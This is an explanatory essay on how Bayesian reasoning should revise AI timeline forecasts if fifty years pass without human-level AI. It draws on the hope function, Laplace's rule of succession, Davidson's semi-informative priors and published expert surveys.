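# How much should AI timeline forecasts change if fifty years pass without human-level AI?

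## What does the fifty-year test ask?

A fifty-year test is a rule, set in advance, for judging forecasts about artificial intelligence. If fifty years pass without human-level AI, that counts against the prevailing expectation by a stated amount. Human-level AI means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. The prevailing expectation is what most informed forecasters believe, on the day the test begins, about when such AI will arrive.

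Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving within fifty years, and it does not arrive. The forecast allowed a 10% chance of this, but people who relied on it still have to decide how far to lower their confidence in the reasoning behind it. They also have to consider whether fifty years was a sensible point at which to check, or whether thirty or eighty would have been more informative. And they need to decide what to do if other well-informed people look back over the same half-century and still disagree. Alan Turing set his own 1950 forecast about thinking machines roughly fifty years ahead, but the same questions apply to any horizon, meaning any date at which people agree beforehand to treat non-arrival as evidence.

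### What a timeline contains

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which human-level AI arrives, but AI researchers often give theirs as a single year, which is a poor summary. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, illustrates this with the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known advocate of early dates. Kokotajlo then thought 2028 the most likely single year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, yet he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by that point. His median was 2030, and he put a tenth of his probability on dates after about 2050. Someone who hears only "2028" or "2030" will picture a much narrower range of dates. Ord adds that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

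Kokotajlo had already faced such complaints. In April 2025 his group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and newspapers later reported that he had pushed back the date. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group objected that several articles had compared an old modal year, the single most likely one, with a new median, the date by which arrival is 50% likely. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a smaller shift than the headlines implied.

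An invented timeline illustrates the other terms. A forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, 50% within twenty-five and 90% within fifty. The forecaster assigns the remaining 10% to the following hundred years and spreads the probability evenly within each period. Year 10 is then the 10% point, year 25 the median and year 50 the 90% point.

The survival probability is the probability that human-level AI has not arrived by a given date. It is 50% at year 25 and 10% at year 50. The hazard rate is the chance that it arrives in the next year if it has not arrived yet. This equals the probability the forecaster originally placed on that year divided by the survival probability. At year 25, the forecaster's original probability for the next year is 1.6 percentage points (40 points over 25 years), so the hazard rate is 1.6 divided by 50, or 3.2%.

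| Years without arrival | Survival probability | Hazard rate, next year | Median date, given no arrival so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | year 25 |
| 10 | 90% | 3% | year 28 |
| 25 | 50% | 3.2% | year 41 |
| 40 | 26% | 6% | year 48 |
| 49 | 11.6% | 14% | year 92 |
| 50 | 10% | 1% | year 100 |

The hazard rate rises for fifty years and then drops sharply. The drop is sudden because the probability was spread evenly, and a smoother curve would fall more gradually. The rate falls at all because the forecaster initially believed that AI would very probably arrive within fifty years and that, if it didn't, it might take a very long time.

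Some real forecasts come close to this shape. When Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, he gave most attention to a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists. Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. The survey was published in 2014, so the scientists were in effect giving a 90% chance within fifty-six years.

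Other forecasts need interpreting before anyone can test them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 poll about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The poll defined AGI as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nine-tenths of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median answers gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

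The panel's unconditional median falls somewhere in the later 2050s, not at the 2050 in that list, because multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives only about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are rough, because medians from separate questions do not strictly multiply. By the same arithmetic, the chance that human-level AI has still not arrived by 2076, fifty years after the poll, is between 20% and 40%. That outcome would not greatly surprise this panel, but it should surprise the AI Futures Project much more. In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

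### What an empty drawer tells the searcher

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, and its simplest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

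*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) gives the example of a lost letter. An assistant files letters in a desk 80% of the time and leaves them somewhere else the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, and a filed letter is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone opens four drawers, finds nothing, and wants to know how likely it is now that the letter is in the desk.

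The prior odds are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1 in favour of the desk. The chance of finding four empty drawers is one half if the letter is in the desk and 1 if it is elsewhere. The likelihood ratio is 1/2, so the posterior odds are 2 to 1, and the probability drops from 80% to 67%. After seven empty drawers, the likelihood ratio is 1/8, the odds are 1 to 2, and the probability is 33%. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* reaches the same answers with a shortcut. It represents "somewhere else" as two imaginary locked drawers, making ten equally likely places. After four failures, six places remain and the searcher can open four of them, so the probability is 4/6, or 67%.

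People find this surprisingly hard. Falk and her co-authors gave 61 students such problems, some about the desk and some about waiting for a late bus, and nobody who gave numbers got all three in a set right. Many refused to revise at all. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others subtracted ten percentage points for every empty drawer, which gives 10% after seven empty drawers instead of the correct 33%. Both mistakes also appear in arguments about AI. Some enthusiasts don't lower their forecasts however many years pass without human-level AI, and some sceptics lower theirs too much for each year that passes.

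In a fifty-year test, the evidence is that human-level AI has not arrived by the horizon. The probability of that evidence under any hypothesis is the hypothesis's survival probability, the chance it gives to human-level AI not arriving by then. For the forecaster who gave a 90% chance of arrival, this is 10%, which is one of the two terms in the likelihood ratio. The other term has to come from a rival hypothesis, and the natural choice is the long-delay alternative, which holds that human-level AI is much further off than the prevailing expectation. Without a survival probability for that rival, we can't work out how much to revise when human-level AI doesn't arrive.

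### Losing trust and moving the date

If fifty years pass without human-level AI, a forecaster can revise both their trust in the view that produced the forecast and the date they expect human-level AI to arrive. People often confuse these two revisions.

As the desk drawers turn up empty, the probability that the letter is in the desk falls from 80% at the start to 67% after four failures and 33% after seven. Meanwhile, the probability that the *next* drawer holds it rises from 10% to 17% and then 33%. Falk and colleagues call these the long-term and short-term hope, and only 12 of their 61 students saw that the first falls while the second rises. The short-term hope rises only if the search uses up its hiding places. If the searcher forgets which drawers are done and picks at random every time, both probabilities fall, to about 70% for the desk and just under 9% for the next try after four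 failures. The hazard rate after fifty years without human-level AI therefore depends partly on whether AI research resembles the orderly search or the forgetful one.

With the invented timeline, the median date moves later even if the forecaster's trust in the original view doesn't change. The median starts at year 25, moves to year 41 after twenty-five years, and reaches year 100 after fifty. The forecaster has only ruled out the dates that have passed. A forecaster who also loses trust in the original view shifts weight from it to the long-delay alternative. That pushes the date back too, which is probably why the two changes get confused.

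A forecaster who only ever postpones the predicted date can keep doing so indefinitely. Muehlhauser, judging a chart of published predictions by eye, thought the median had slipped by about one year per calendar year, always staying ten to fifty years away. The slippage did not last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models all moving towards earlier dates over the past five years. A fifty-year test still guards against the pattern Muehlhauser described, because it records the horizon and the size of the revision in advance, so forecasters must consider on a known date whether to trust their forecasts.

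Forecasters can also change a date for reasons that have little to do with trust. When Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to the end of 2030, the AI Futures Project said that its main beliefs had not changed. It still thought that AGI would come eventually and might come soon, and that nobody could name the year with confidence. Ten months later, Lifland and colleagues brought their dates sharply forward again, mostly because METR, an outside evaluator, had estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research.

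### Whether 90% meant 90%

All this arithmetic assumes the forecaster's 90% is reliable. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events given 90% happen about 90% of the time, and so on. Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so one result is only weak evidence about it. About one in ten of a calibrated forecaster's 90% forecasts will fail, and the forecast of human-level AI may be one of them.

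AI experts have some record on smaller questions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 of them forecast particular feats. Of the feats the experts had been 90% sure AI would have managed by then, it found only one that AI had not, which was beating people at the video game Angry Birds. That is a good record, but it covers narrow tasks over a few years. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts for the arrival of AGI, so anyone who trusts a 90% forecast about human-level AI is relying on experts' record on other questions.

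The result can also depend on which definition of "human-level" the forecaster uses. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. A fifty-year test begun in 2023 would end in 2073, 26 years after the first date and 43 years before the second.

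## How strongly does non-arrival count against the prevailing expectation?

After fifty years without human-level AI, how much trust the prevailing expectation keeps depends on how its survival probability compares with that of the long-delay alternative. Call the two views P and L, and write S_P(t) and S_L(t) for their survival probabilities after t years. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second, so Bayes' rule becomes:

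odds of P against L after t years = starting odds × S_P(t) ÷ S_L(t)

The ratio depends as much on the rival as on the prevailing expectation, since doubling S_L halves it just as halving S_P does. For a prevailing expectation that gave a 90% chance of arrival within fifty years, the table shows how much trust remains after non-arrival, against different rivals.

| Chance of arrival by year 50 under the rival | Likelihood ratio | Trust, if it began at 50% | Trust, if it began at 80% | Trust, if it began at 95% |
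|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 90% |
| 50% | 1 to 5 | 17% | 44% | 79% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10% | 31% | 68% |
| 0% | 1 to 10 | 9% | 29% | 66% |

If the only rival is a slightly slower version of the same forecast, as in the top row, fifty years without human-level AI should reduce trust in the prevailing expectation only modestly. The bottom row shows the worst case. A 90% forecast leaves a 10% chance of non-arrival, and a rival can assign it at most 100%, so the evidence can favor the rival by at most a factor of ten. Someone who began with 80% trust in the forecast should therefore not go below 29% on this evidence alone. Trust can fall further if the forecast was more confident. Had the prevailing expectation given a 99% chance of arrival, the same rival as in the third row would have brought 80% trust down to about 4%.

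Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon built a toy model in 2012 that shows the same dependence on the rival hypothesis, and the online edition of the chapter by Falk and colleagues reprints it. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias once a year, and AI arrives if it lands heads. If the chance of heads is 10%, the chance of fifty-six failures in a row is 0.3%. If the chance of heads is 1%, the chance of that run is 57%, and if it is one in a million, the run is almost certain. Fifty-six years without AI are therefore strong evidence against a 10% annual chance, but they barely help distinguish a 1% chance from one in a million. Muehlhauser and Salamon concluded that such a run barely changes the relative odds of "two hundred years" and "two million years".

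### Fifty empty years in numbers

The rest of the argument uses the example of a forecaster who assigns 80% probability to the prevailing expectation and 20% to the long-delay alternative.

Under the prevailing expectation, human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by year 25 and a 90% chance by year 50. The invented timeline used earlier had the same two points, but this one follows a smooth lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a scale where equal steps multiply the number of years by the same factor. Because the 90% point is twice the median, the 10% point is half the median, in the middle of year 13. The chance of arrival after year 100 is about one in two hundred.

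Some experts have given dates close to these. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports the results of Müller and Bostrom's survey for each group of respondents. The median answers from people at conferences on artificial general intelligence were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2065. Those dates are about 10, 28 and 53 years after 2012, the earliest year respondents could choose.

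The long-delay alternative has a constant hazard rate of about 0.21% a year. That gives a 10% chance of arrival by year 50 and a median arrival time of 329 years.

A forecaster's beliefs can be represented as 1,000 equally likely futures. The prevailing expectation is right in 800 of them and the long-delay alternative in 200. After fifty years, human-level AI is still missing from 80 of the first group and 180 of the second. A forecaster who has seen no human-level AI by then must be in one of these 260 futures. The prevailing expectation is right in 80 of them, so its probability falls from 80% to 31%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since starting odds of 4 to 1, multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 1 to 9, become 4 to 9.

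At the start, the chance of AI arriving within the next fifty years was 74%, from 720 of the prevailing-expectation futures and 20 of the others. After fifty years without arrival, AI arrives before year 100 in about 76 of the 80 remaining prevailing-expectation futures and 18 of the 180 others, so the chance of arrival within the next fifty years falls to 94 out of 260, or 36%.

By contrast, the chance of arrival in the next *ten* years rises from 4% at the outset to 16% at year fifty. AI arrives in the first decade in about 40 of the 1,000 futures, and in the decade after year fifty in about 42 of the 260 still without it. The number of arrivals is nearly the same, but it is a larger share of the futures that remain.

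| Years without arrival | Trust in the prevailing expectation | Chance of arrival in the next 10 years | Chance of arrival in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4% | 74% |
| 10 | 80% | 25% | 77% |
| 20 | 73% | 33% | 73% |
| 30 | 61% | 30% | 62% |
| 40 | 46% | 23% | 49% |
| 50 | 31% | 16% | 36% |
| 60 | 19% | 11% | 26% |

The probability of arrival within the next ten years starts at 4%, peaks at about a third around year 20, and falls to 16% by year fifty. It is still higher than at the start only because the prevailing expectation gave arrival in the first ten years so little chance. So a forecaster at year fifty can trust that expectation much less than they did at the start, yet give arrival in the next ten years four times the probability they gave it then.

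### Why the two chances part company

This is the hope function from the search of the desk drawers, where the chance that the letter was in the desk at all fell as the chance of finding it in the next drawer rose. Falk and colleagues give formulas for both. If the desk has n drawers and the starting probability that the letter is in the desk is H, then after i empty drawers:

chance that the letter is in the desk = H × (n − i) ÷ (n − iH)

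chance that it is in the next drawer = H ÷ (n − iH)

With H at 80% and eight drawers, four failures give 67% and 17%, as in the earlier example. Each failure makes both denominators smaller. In the first formula, the numerator shrinks by a larger proportion than the denominator, because fewer drawers are left for the letter to be in.

The chapter illustrates both movements with a story about the geneticist Raphael Falk, whose dean had said he might telephone between ten and eleven one morning. Falk was putting bottles of fruit flies to sleep with ether and searching them for a rare mutant, and if the call interrupted him, the flies could wake up and escape. By half past ten he thought it less and less likely that the dean would call, but he was also more and more nervous about starting another bottle. Both reactions were justified, because the chance of a call at any time that morning had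 fallen while the chance of one in the next few minutes had risen. The chapter reports a similar pattern in marriage statistics from several societies. Between the ages of about 18 and 30, people who stay single for several years become less likely ever to marry, yet for a while their chance of marrying within the next year keeps rising.

About two-thirds of the students' answers in the experiment held fixed either the total probability for the desk or the probability for each drawer. All the students had taken some statistics and had learned that past coin tosses don't affect later ones. Their written explanations suggest that several answered as they did because they wrongly applied this lesson to the desk. They treated the 80% as a fixed property of the desk, when it described what the searcher knew. One compared the drawers to a lottery in which past losses make no difference.

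Falk and her co-authors then made the problem easier by adding the two locked drawers to a picture of the desk. A third of a new group of 54 people solved it. Right afterward, the same people tried a version about waiting at night for a bus that may have stopped running. It needs the same arithmetic, but none of them solved it. In a survey of 109 students in Jerusalem, 44% solved one question about the locked drawers and 67% solved the other, but again nobody solved the bus problem.

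The authors suggest that people can see a locked drawer but have no place in which to picture a bus that isn't running. Waiting for human-level AI is like waiting for the bus, because nobody can see the futures in which it takes three centuries. People therefore probably give those futures too little weight as they wait, though an experiment with students and buses is weak evidence about professional forecasters.

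### Waiting with a fixed view, and with a mixed one

How much a forecaster should update on years without human-level AI also depends on the shape of their probability distribution over arrival dates. The simplest case is a constant hazard rate that the forecaster is certain about. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) sets out the standard result: the probability of lasting from one date to a later one is the later survival probability divided by the earlier one. A constant hazard is the only case in which this ratio depends solely on the time between the two dates. Someone certain of the long-delay alternative would therefore put the median remaining wait at 329 years on the first day, at year fifty, and at any later date without human-level AI.

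Someone certain of the lognormal starts with a median wait of 25 years, which shrinks to 11 by year 25. After that it barely changes, and at years 50 and 60 it is still about 11 years. The wait levels off because a lognormal hazard rate rises to a peak and then declines, as *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) notes in a study of how long stored facts stay current. Here the peak comes at about year 41, when the chance of arrival in the next year is roughly 6%.

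Falk and colleagues discuss a story in which Sherlock Holmes is in the same position. He is sure that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon contains a pearl, so each empty bust makes him more confident about the next one, and no number of empty busts could make him doubt the theory. They add that a sensible observer would have begun with some doubt.

Our forecaster, who has 80% trust in the lognormal and 20% in the alternative, behaves like neither of these people.

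| What the forecaster believes | Median wait at the start | Median wait at year 25 | Median wait at year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, for certain | 329 years | 329 years | 329 years |
| Lognormal, for certain | 25 years | 11 years | 11 years |
| 80% lognormal, 20% constant hazard | 29 years | 20 years | 155 years |

Trust in the prevailing expectation falls gradually, even though the median wait jumps in the last row, from 55 years at year 40 to nearly three times that ten years later. While the lognormal holds most of the remaining probability, the median date is soon. Once trust drops below about a half, the median has to fall somewhere in the centuries that the long-delay alternative covers. Anyone who follows only a forecaster's median could easily mistake the jump for a sudden loss of confidence.

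Mixing produces a falling hazard rate even when every ingredient has a constant one. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026), a paper on human mortality, credits the result to Vaupel and Yashin in 1985. In a population where each person's risk of death is constant but some people run higher risks than others, the high-risk people tend to die first, so the average risk among the survivors falls. Hypotheses about AI drop out in the same way. A forecaster torn equally between a 5% and a 0.2% chance each year begins with an average of 2.6%. After fifty empty years the first hypothesis has lost nearly all its weight and the average is 0.6%. (Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for forecasting from a run of failures, comes from mixing every possible constant hazard in equal proportions.)

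Uncertainty about a model's parameters can make very long waits much more likely. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. If the modeller knows all the parameters, only chance affects the date, and very long waits are extremely rare. If the modeller is unsure about a parameter for the returns to research, the probability of still waiting after t years shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. The expected wait is then infinite, even among cases where the explosion is bound to happen. A 1/t tail also implies that someone who has already waited a long time has about an even chance of waiting as long again.

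The effect of non-arrival also depends on how narrow the original forecast was. In *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, participants applied the hope function to AI, starting with 90% confidence that it was possible at all. One participant spread the arrival date evenly over the century from 2000. If AI had still not arrived, confidence that it was possible would fall only to about 82% by 2050 and 47% by 2090. A bell curve centred on 2050, with a standard deviation of ten years, also gave 82% in 2050 but only 17% by 2070, because nearly all the dates it favoured would have passed by then.

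The same participant also tried treating AI as a series of breakthroughs, each arriving at random, with the total expected to take fifty years. If one breakthrough was enough, confidence was still 55% in 2099, but if five were necessary, it had dropped to 22%. Confidence fell further with five because random delays tend to average out, which makes their total easier to predict than a single delay. The forecast therefore covers a narrower range of dates, and confidence in it falls more when those dates pass. Another participant had found the result puzzling because a longer list of requirements sounds like the more cautious theory.

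### Adding the possibility of "never"

The participants in that thread were weighing AI in this century against no AI at all. Our forecaster has so far assumed that human-level AI will eventually arrive, even if it takes several centuries. If the forecaster moves half the probability of a long delay to "never", the 1,000 futures divide into 800 for the prevailing expectation, 100 for long delay and 100 for "never".

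After fifty years without human-level AI, 80 futures remain under the prevailing expectation, 90 under the other view and 100 under "never". Trust in the prevailing expectation is therefore 80 out of 270, or 30%, almost the same as before. The chance of arrival in the next fifty years is 31% instead of 36%. The probability of "never" has risen from 10% to 37%, although nobody has discovered any obstacle to human-level AI. It rises because the fifty years ruled out some futures under each of the other views but none under "never".

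Fifty years without human-level AI tell the forecaster very little about whether it is slow or impossible, because that outcome had a 90% probability under long delay and 100% under "never". After 100 years without it, 4 futures remain under the prevailing expectation, 81 under long delay and 100 under "never". The probability of "never" is then 54%, so the forecaster no longer has a median arrival date.

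Real forecasters do keep some probability for "never", but they don't always mean that human-level AI is impossible. Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick "never" instead of giving a year. Notes to forecasts by the group Samotsvety (2023) put the chance that AGI ever arrives at only 80% to 90%, because some catastrophe might come first.

With this second kind of "never", a forecaster who reaches year fifty in a working civilisation can rule out the catastrophes that would have happened by then. If half the catastrophes would have happened in those fifty years, only 50 of the 100 "never" futures remain, out of 220 futures in total. The probability of "never" then falls from 37% to 23%, and trust in the prevailing expectation is 36%. Anyone setting up a fifty-year test should therefore write down what they mean by "never".

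### A wrong approach or a hard problem

The likelihood ratio lowers trust in the prevailing expectation as a whole, but people usually hold such a view for several reasons. They might believe, for instance, that a particular line of research will work and that the problem is fairly easy once somebody has the right method. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the economist Nicholas Wu (2026) studies how failure affects each belief.

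In Wu's model, a solver can spend resources to think up new approaches to a problem. The solver doesn't know whether each approach is sound or flawed, or whether the problem is easy or hard. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a sound one succeeds at a random time, which comes sooner on average if the problem is easy. One of Wu's examples is a computer scientist trying to build AGI who doesn't know which architecture to use or how large the system has to be.

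In an example adapted from Wu, each approach has a 75% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. One unit of effort on a sound approach succeeds 86% of the time if the problem is easy and 22% of the time if it is hard.

The solver puts one unit of work into approach A and fails. The chance that A is sound drops from 75% to 58%, and the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 70%. The solver then puts one unit into approach B and fails again. The chance that the problem is hard rises to 85%. The chance that A is sound also rises, to 64%, although nobody has done any more work on it, because B's failure makes the problem's difficulty a likelier explanation for A's failure.

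Even so, effort on A is less likely to succeed than it was before B failed, because a hard problem takes a long time to solve even with a sound approach. But returning to A may now be a better use of time than thinking up approach C. Wu proves that if the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is never to return to an abandoned approach. If the difficulty is unknown, the best policy is to alternate between trying new approaches and reviving old ones.

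Falk and colleagues had already proposed a variation on the desk problem in which a careless searcher can open the right drawer and miss the letter. Similarly, when a problem is hard, even a careful researcher can try the right approach and fail to find the solution.

In the model, the strength of the evidence depends on how many approaches were tried as well as how much effort was spent. If the solver keeps failing with the same few approaches, they eventually become convinced that all of them are flawed. A flawed approach would have failed whether the problem was easy or hard, so work on it gives no information about difficulty, and the solver's estimate of the difficulty gradually returns to its starting value. If researchers spent fifty years on two or three methods, their failure would count heavily against those methods but much less in favour of the long-delay alternative. Fifty years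 of failure across many methods would be much stronger evidence that the problem itself is hard.

Wu also considers the case where "hard" means impossible, in which the solver stops looking for new approaches after a finite number. If "hard" only means slow, the solver never stops, because whenever they become convinced that every existing approach is flawed, a new one again looks worth trying.

### What each quiet year should do

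A forecaster who plans a fifty-year test can work out today how each result would change their trust in the prevailing expectation. In the running example, there is a 26% chance that human-level AI won't arrive in time, which would lower trust from 80% to 31%. There is a 74% chance that it will arrive in time. This happens in 720 futures where the prevailing expectation is right and 20 where it is wrong, so trust would rise to 97%. The possible fall is 49 percentage points and the possible rise is 17. Weighted by their chances, each comes to about 13 points, so the expected change in trust is zero.

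A forecaster cannot expect a test to raise or lower their confidence on average, because the possible increases and decreases, weighted by their probabilities, always cancel. This rule follows from the law of total expectation, and LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains it. Someone with a small chance of seeing strong evidence in one direction must have a large chance of seeing weak evidence in the other. Anyone who would count the arrival of human-level AI as evidence for their theory must therefore count its absence as some evidence against it.

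The same balance holds over a single year. At year 40, the forecaster has 46% trust in the prevailing expectation and sees a 3% chance that human-level AI will arrive in the coming year. Its arrival would raise trust by about 51 points, to 96%, while another year without it would lower trust by 1.6 points, to 44%. Non-arrival is much more likely, so the forecaster should expect to become slightly less confident in most years.

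In this example, no single year without human-level AI lowers trust in the prevailing expectation by more than about 1.6 percentage points. The fiftieth year lowers it by 1.4 points and the fifty-first by 1.3, so the fifty-year mark has no special effect. Trust rises slightly over about the first five years, from 80% to just over 80.1%. Arrival in those years had almost no chance under the prevailing expectation, but a 0.21% chance each year under the long-delay alternative, so early non-arrival very slightly favours the prevailing expectation.

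People often say they would update less smoothly than this. In the 2011 thread on LessWrong, one participant said that without significant progress their estimate would stay the same for thirty years and then fall every year. In the running example, trust has already dropped by 19 points by year 30. The participant's plan makes sense only for someone who thought at the start that AI had almost no chance of arriving in those thirty years.

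Another participant named fifty years as roughly the point at which a good reasoner should admit to being confused. That is a reasonable time to review a forecast. But if a forecaster's trust in the prevailing expectation is still 80% in year 49 and drops to 31% in year 50, the final year's evidence justifies only about one point of that drop, and the rest should have happened earlier.

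## What can be inferred from the count of years or effort alone?

The forecaster in the running example started with two detailed views about AI and a degree of trust in each. Someone who knows almost nothing about AI may know only how many years researchers have tried without success. Several formulas turn that number into a forecast. The formulas are a useful check on more detailed forecasts, but each depends on an assumption about how likely success was at the beginning.

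### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also covers events that have never happened. To apply it to AI, a forecaster treats each year as a trial that either succeeds or fails. The forecaster assumes that the chance of success, p, is unknown but the same every year, and starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

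A game with random numbers between 0 and 1 shows where the rule comes from. The first number drawn sets p. After that the player draws one number a year, and the year succeeds if its number is below p. If fifty years in a row have failed, p must be the lowest of the 51 numbers drawn so far, and the next year succeeds only if its number is lower still. A new random number is equally likely to take any of the 52 places in the order, so it has a 1/52 chance of taking the lowest. After n failures:

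chance of success in the next year = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

In the same game, fifty failures in a row happen only if the first number is the lowest of 51, which has a probability of 1/51. Seventy failures in a row have a probability of 1/71. After fifty years of failure, the chance of twenty more is therefore 51/71, which leaves a 20/71 chance, or about 28%, of success within those twenty years.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He counted 64 years without AGI between 1956, when a Dartmouth College workshop launched AI as a research field, and 2020. The rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

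Davidson thought this was too high because the same rule starts with too high an estimate. With no failures yet, it implies that the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. But people already knew then that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The formula leaves that knowledge out, so only failures lower the estimate, and it is still too high decades later.

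His later post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives a plainer example. By Laplace's rule, the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, had a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. Davidson accepts the rule where the waiting time is the main evidence, as with Christianity, which he expects to last a long time mainly because it already has.

Fifty years without human-level AI would also be evidence against Laplace's rule. The rule gives fifty failures in a row a probability of 2%, while the long-delay alternative from the running example gives them 90%. Someone who began with 80% trust in Laplace's assumptions and 20% in the long-delay alternative would have only 8% trust in Laplace's assumptions after the fifty years, so it would be odd to keep using the 28% figure.

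### A lower chance for the first year

Davidson kept Laplace's idea of a constant but unknown chance and changed the starting beliefs about it. Instead of making every value of p equally likely, he used a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1. Its height at each value of p is proportional to:

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The two settings, a and b, work like successes and failures that the forecaster saw before the real trials began, so Davidson calls them virtual successes and virtual failures. Laplace's rule has one of each. The first-trial probability, the chance of success before anyone has seen a failure, is a ÷ (a + b). Every real failure adds one to b. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n failures:

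chance of success in the next trial = 1 ÷ (N + n/a)

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, fifty years of failure lower the yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/350. The chance of success within the next twenty years is then 20/369, or about 5%. The table gives these figures for other first-trial probabilities, all with one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Chance of fifty failures, judged at the start | Chance of success in year 51 | Chance of success in years 51 to 70 |
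|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2% | 1/52 | 28% |
| 1/50 | 49% | 1/100 | 17% |
| 1/100 | 66% | 1/150 | 12% |
| 1/300 | 86% | 1/350 | 5% |
| 1/1000 | 95% | 1/1050 | 2% |

Fifty years of failure halve the estimated yearly chance of AGI for a forecaster who started at 1/50, but barely change it for one who started at 1/1000. Davidson therefore concluded that forecasters who now give AGI a very low chance in the next decade or two cannot justify it by pointing to the long record of failure. In his calculations, a chance below about 5% by 2036 had to come mostly from assuming that, at the outset of AI research, the problem was likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

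The prevailing expectation does not fit this framework. With one virtual success, a forecaster who gives human-level AI a 90% chance within fifty years must also give it about a 15% chance in the first year and an even chance within six years. Hardly anyone who expects human-level AI within fifty years believes that. Davidson acknowledges that his method does not suit a forecaster who can name a date by which success is very likely. It better suits the long-delay alternative, or a forecaster with no theory about AI.

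### How Davidson chose his numbers

A forecaster who uses the method has to choose four inputs.

| Input | What it controls | Davidson's main choice |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | How easy the problem looked at the start | 1/300 for a year |
| Virtual successes | How slowly failures lower the estimate | 1 |
| Start time | The date from which failures count | 1956 |
| Trial definition | What counts as one attempt | A year, or a 1% increase in research or computing |

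The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson estimated it by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. He thought the best comparison was with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he made a cautious estimate of 1/300 for the first-trial probability, which gives a 25% chance of AGI within the first century. His optimistic estimate was 1/50.

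Two other comparisons set upper limits. Technologies that transform work and society have been so rare that he put the yearly chance of AGI below 1/130. And if every transformative technology that scientists were working on in 2020 had a high yearly chance, we should expect several to arrive each decade, which he thought unrealistic. Famous mathematical conjectures supplied the best data, with about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a yearly chance between 1/1000 and 1/100.

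Davidson chose the number of virtual successes by asking which revisions looked reasonable. Suppose a forecaster starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and sees fifty failures. The chance falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/105 with ten, and 1/600 with 0.1. Davidson found the last two revisions implausible and preferred values between 0.5 and 1. The post *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that Laplace's assumption gives a chance between 0 and 0.0001 no more weight than an equally narrow band around 0.35, although many processes rarely succeed. Using half a virtual success partly answers this objection by giving very small chances much more weight.

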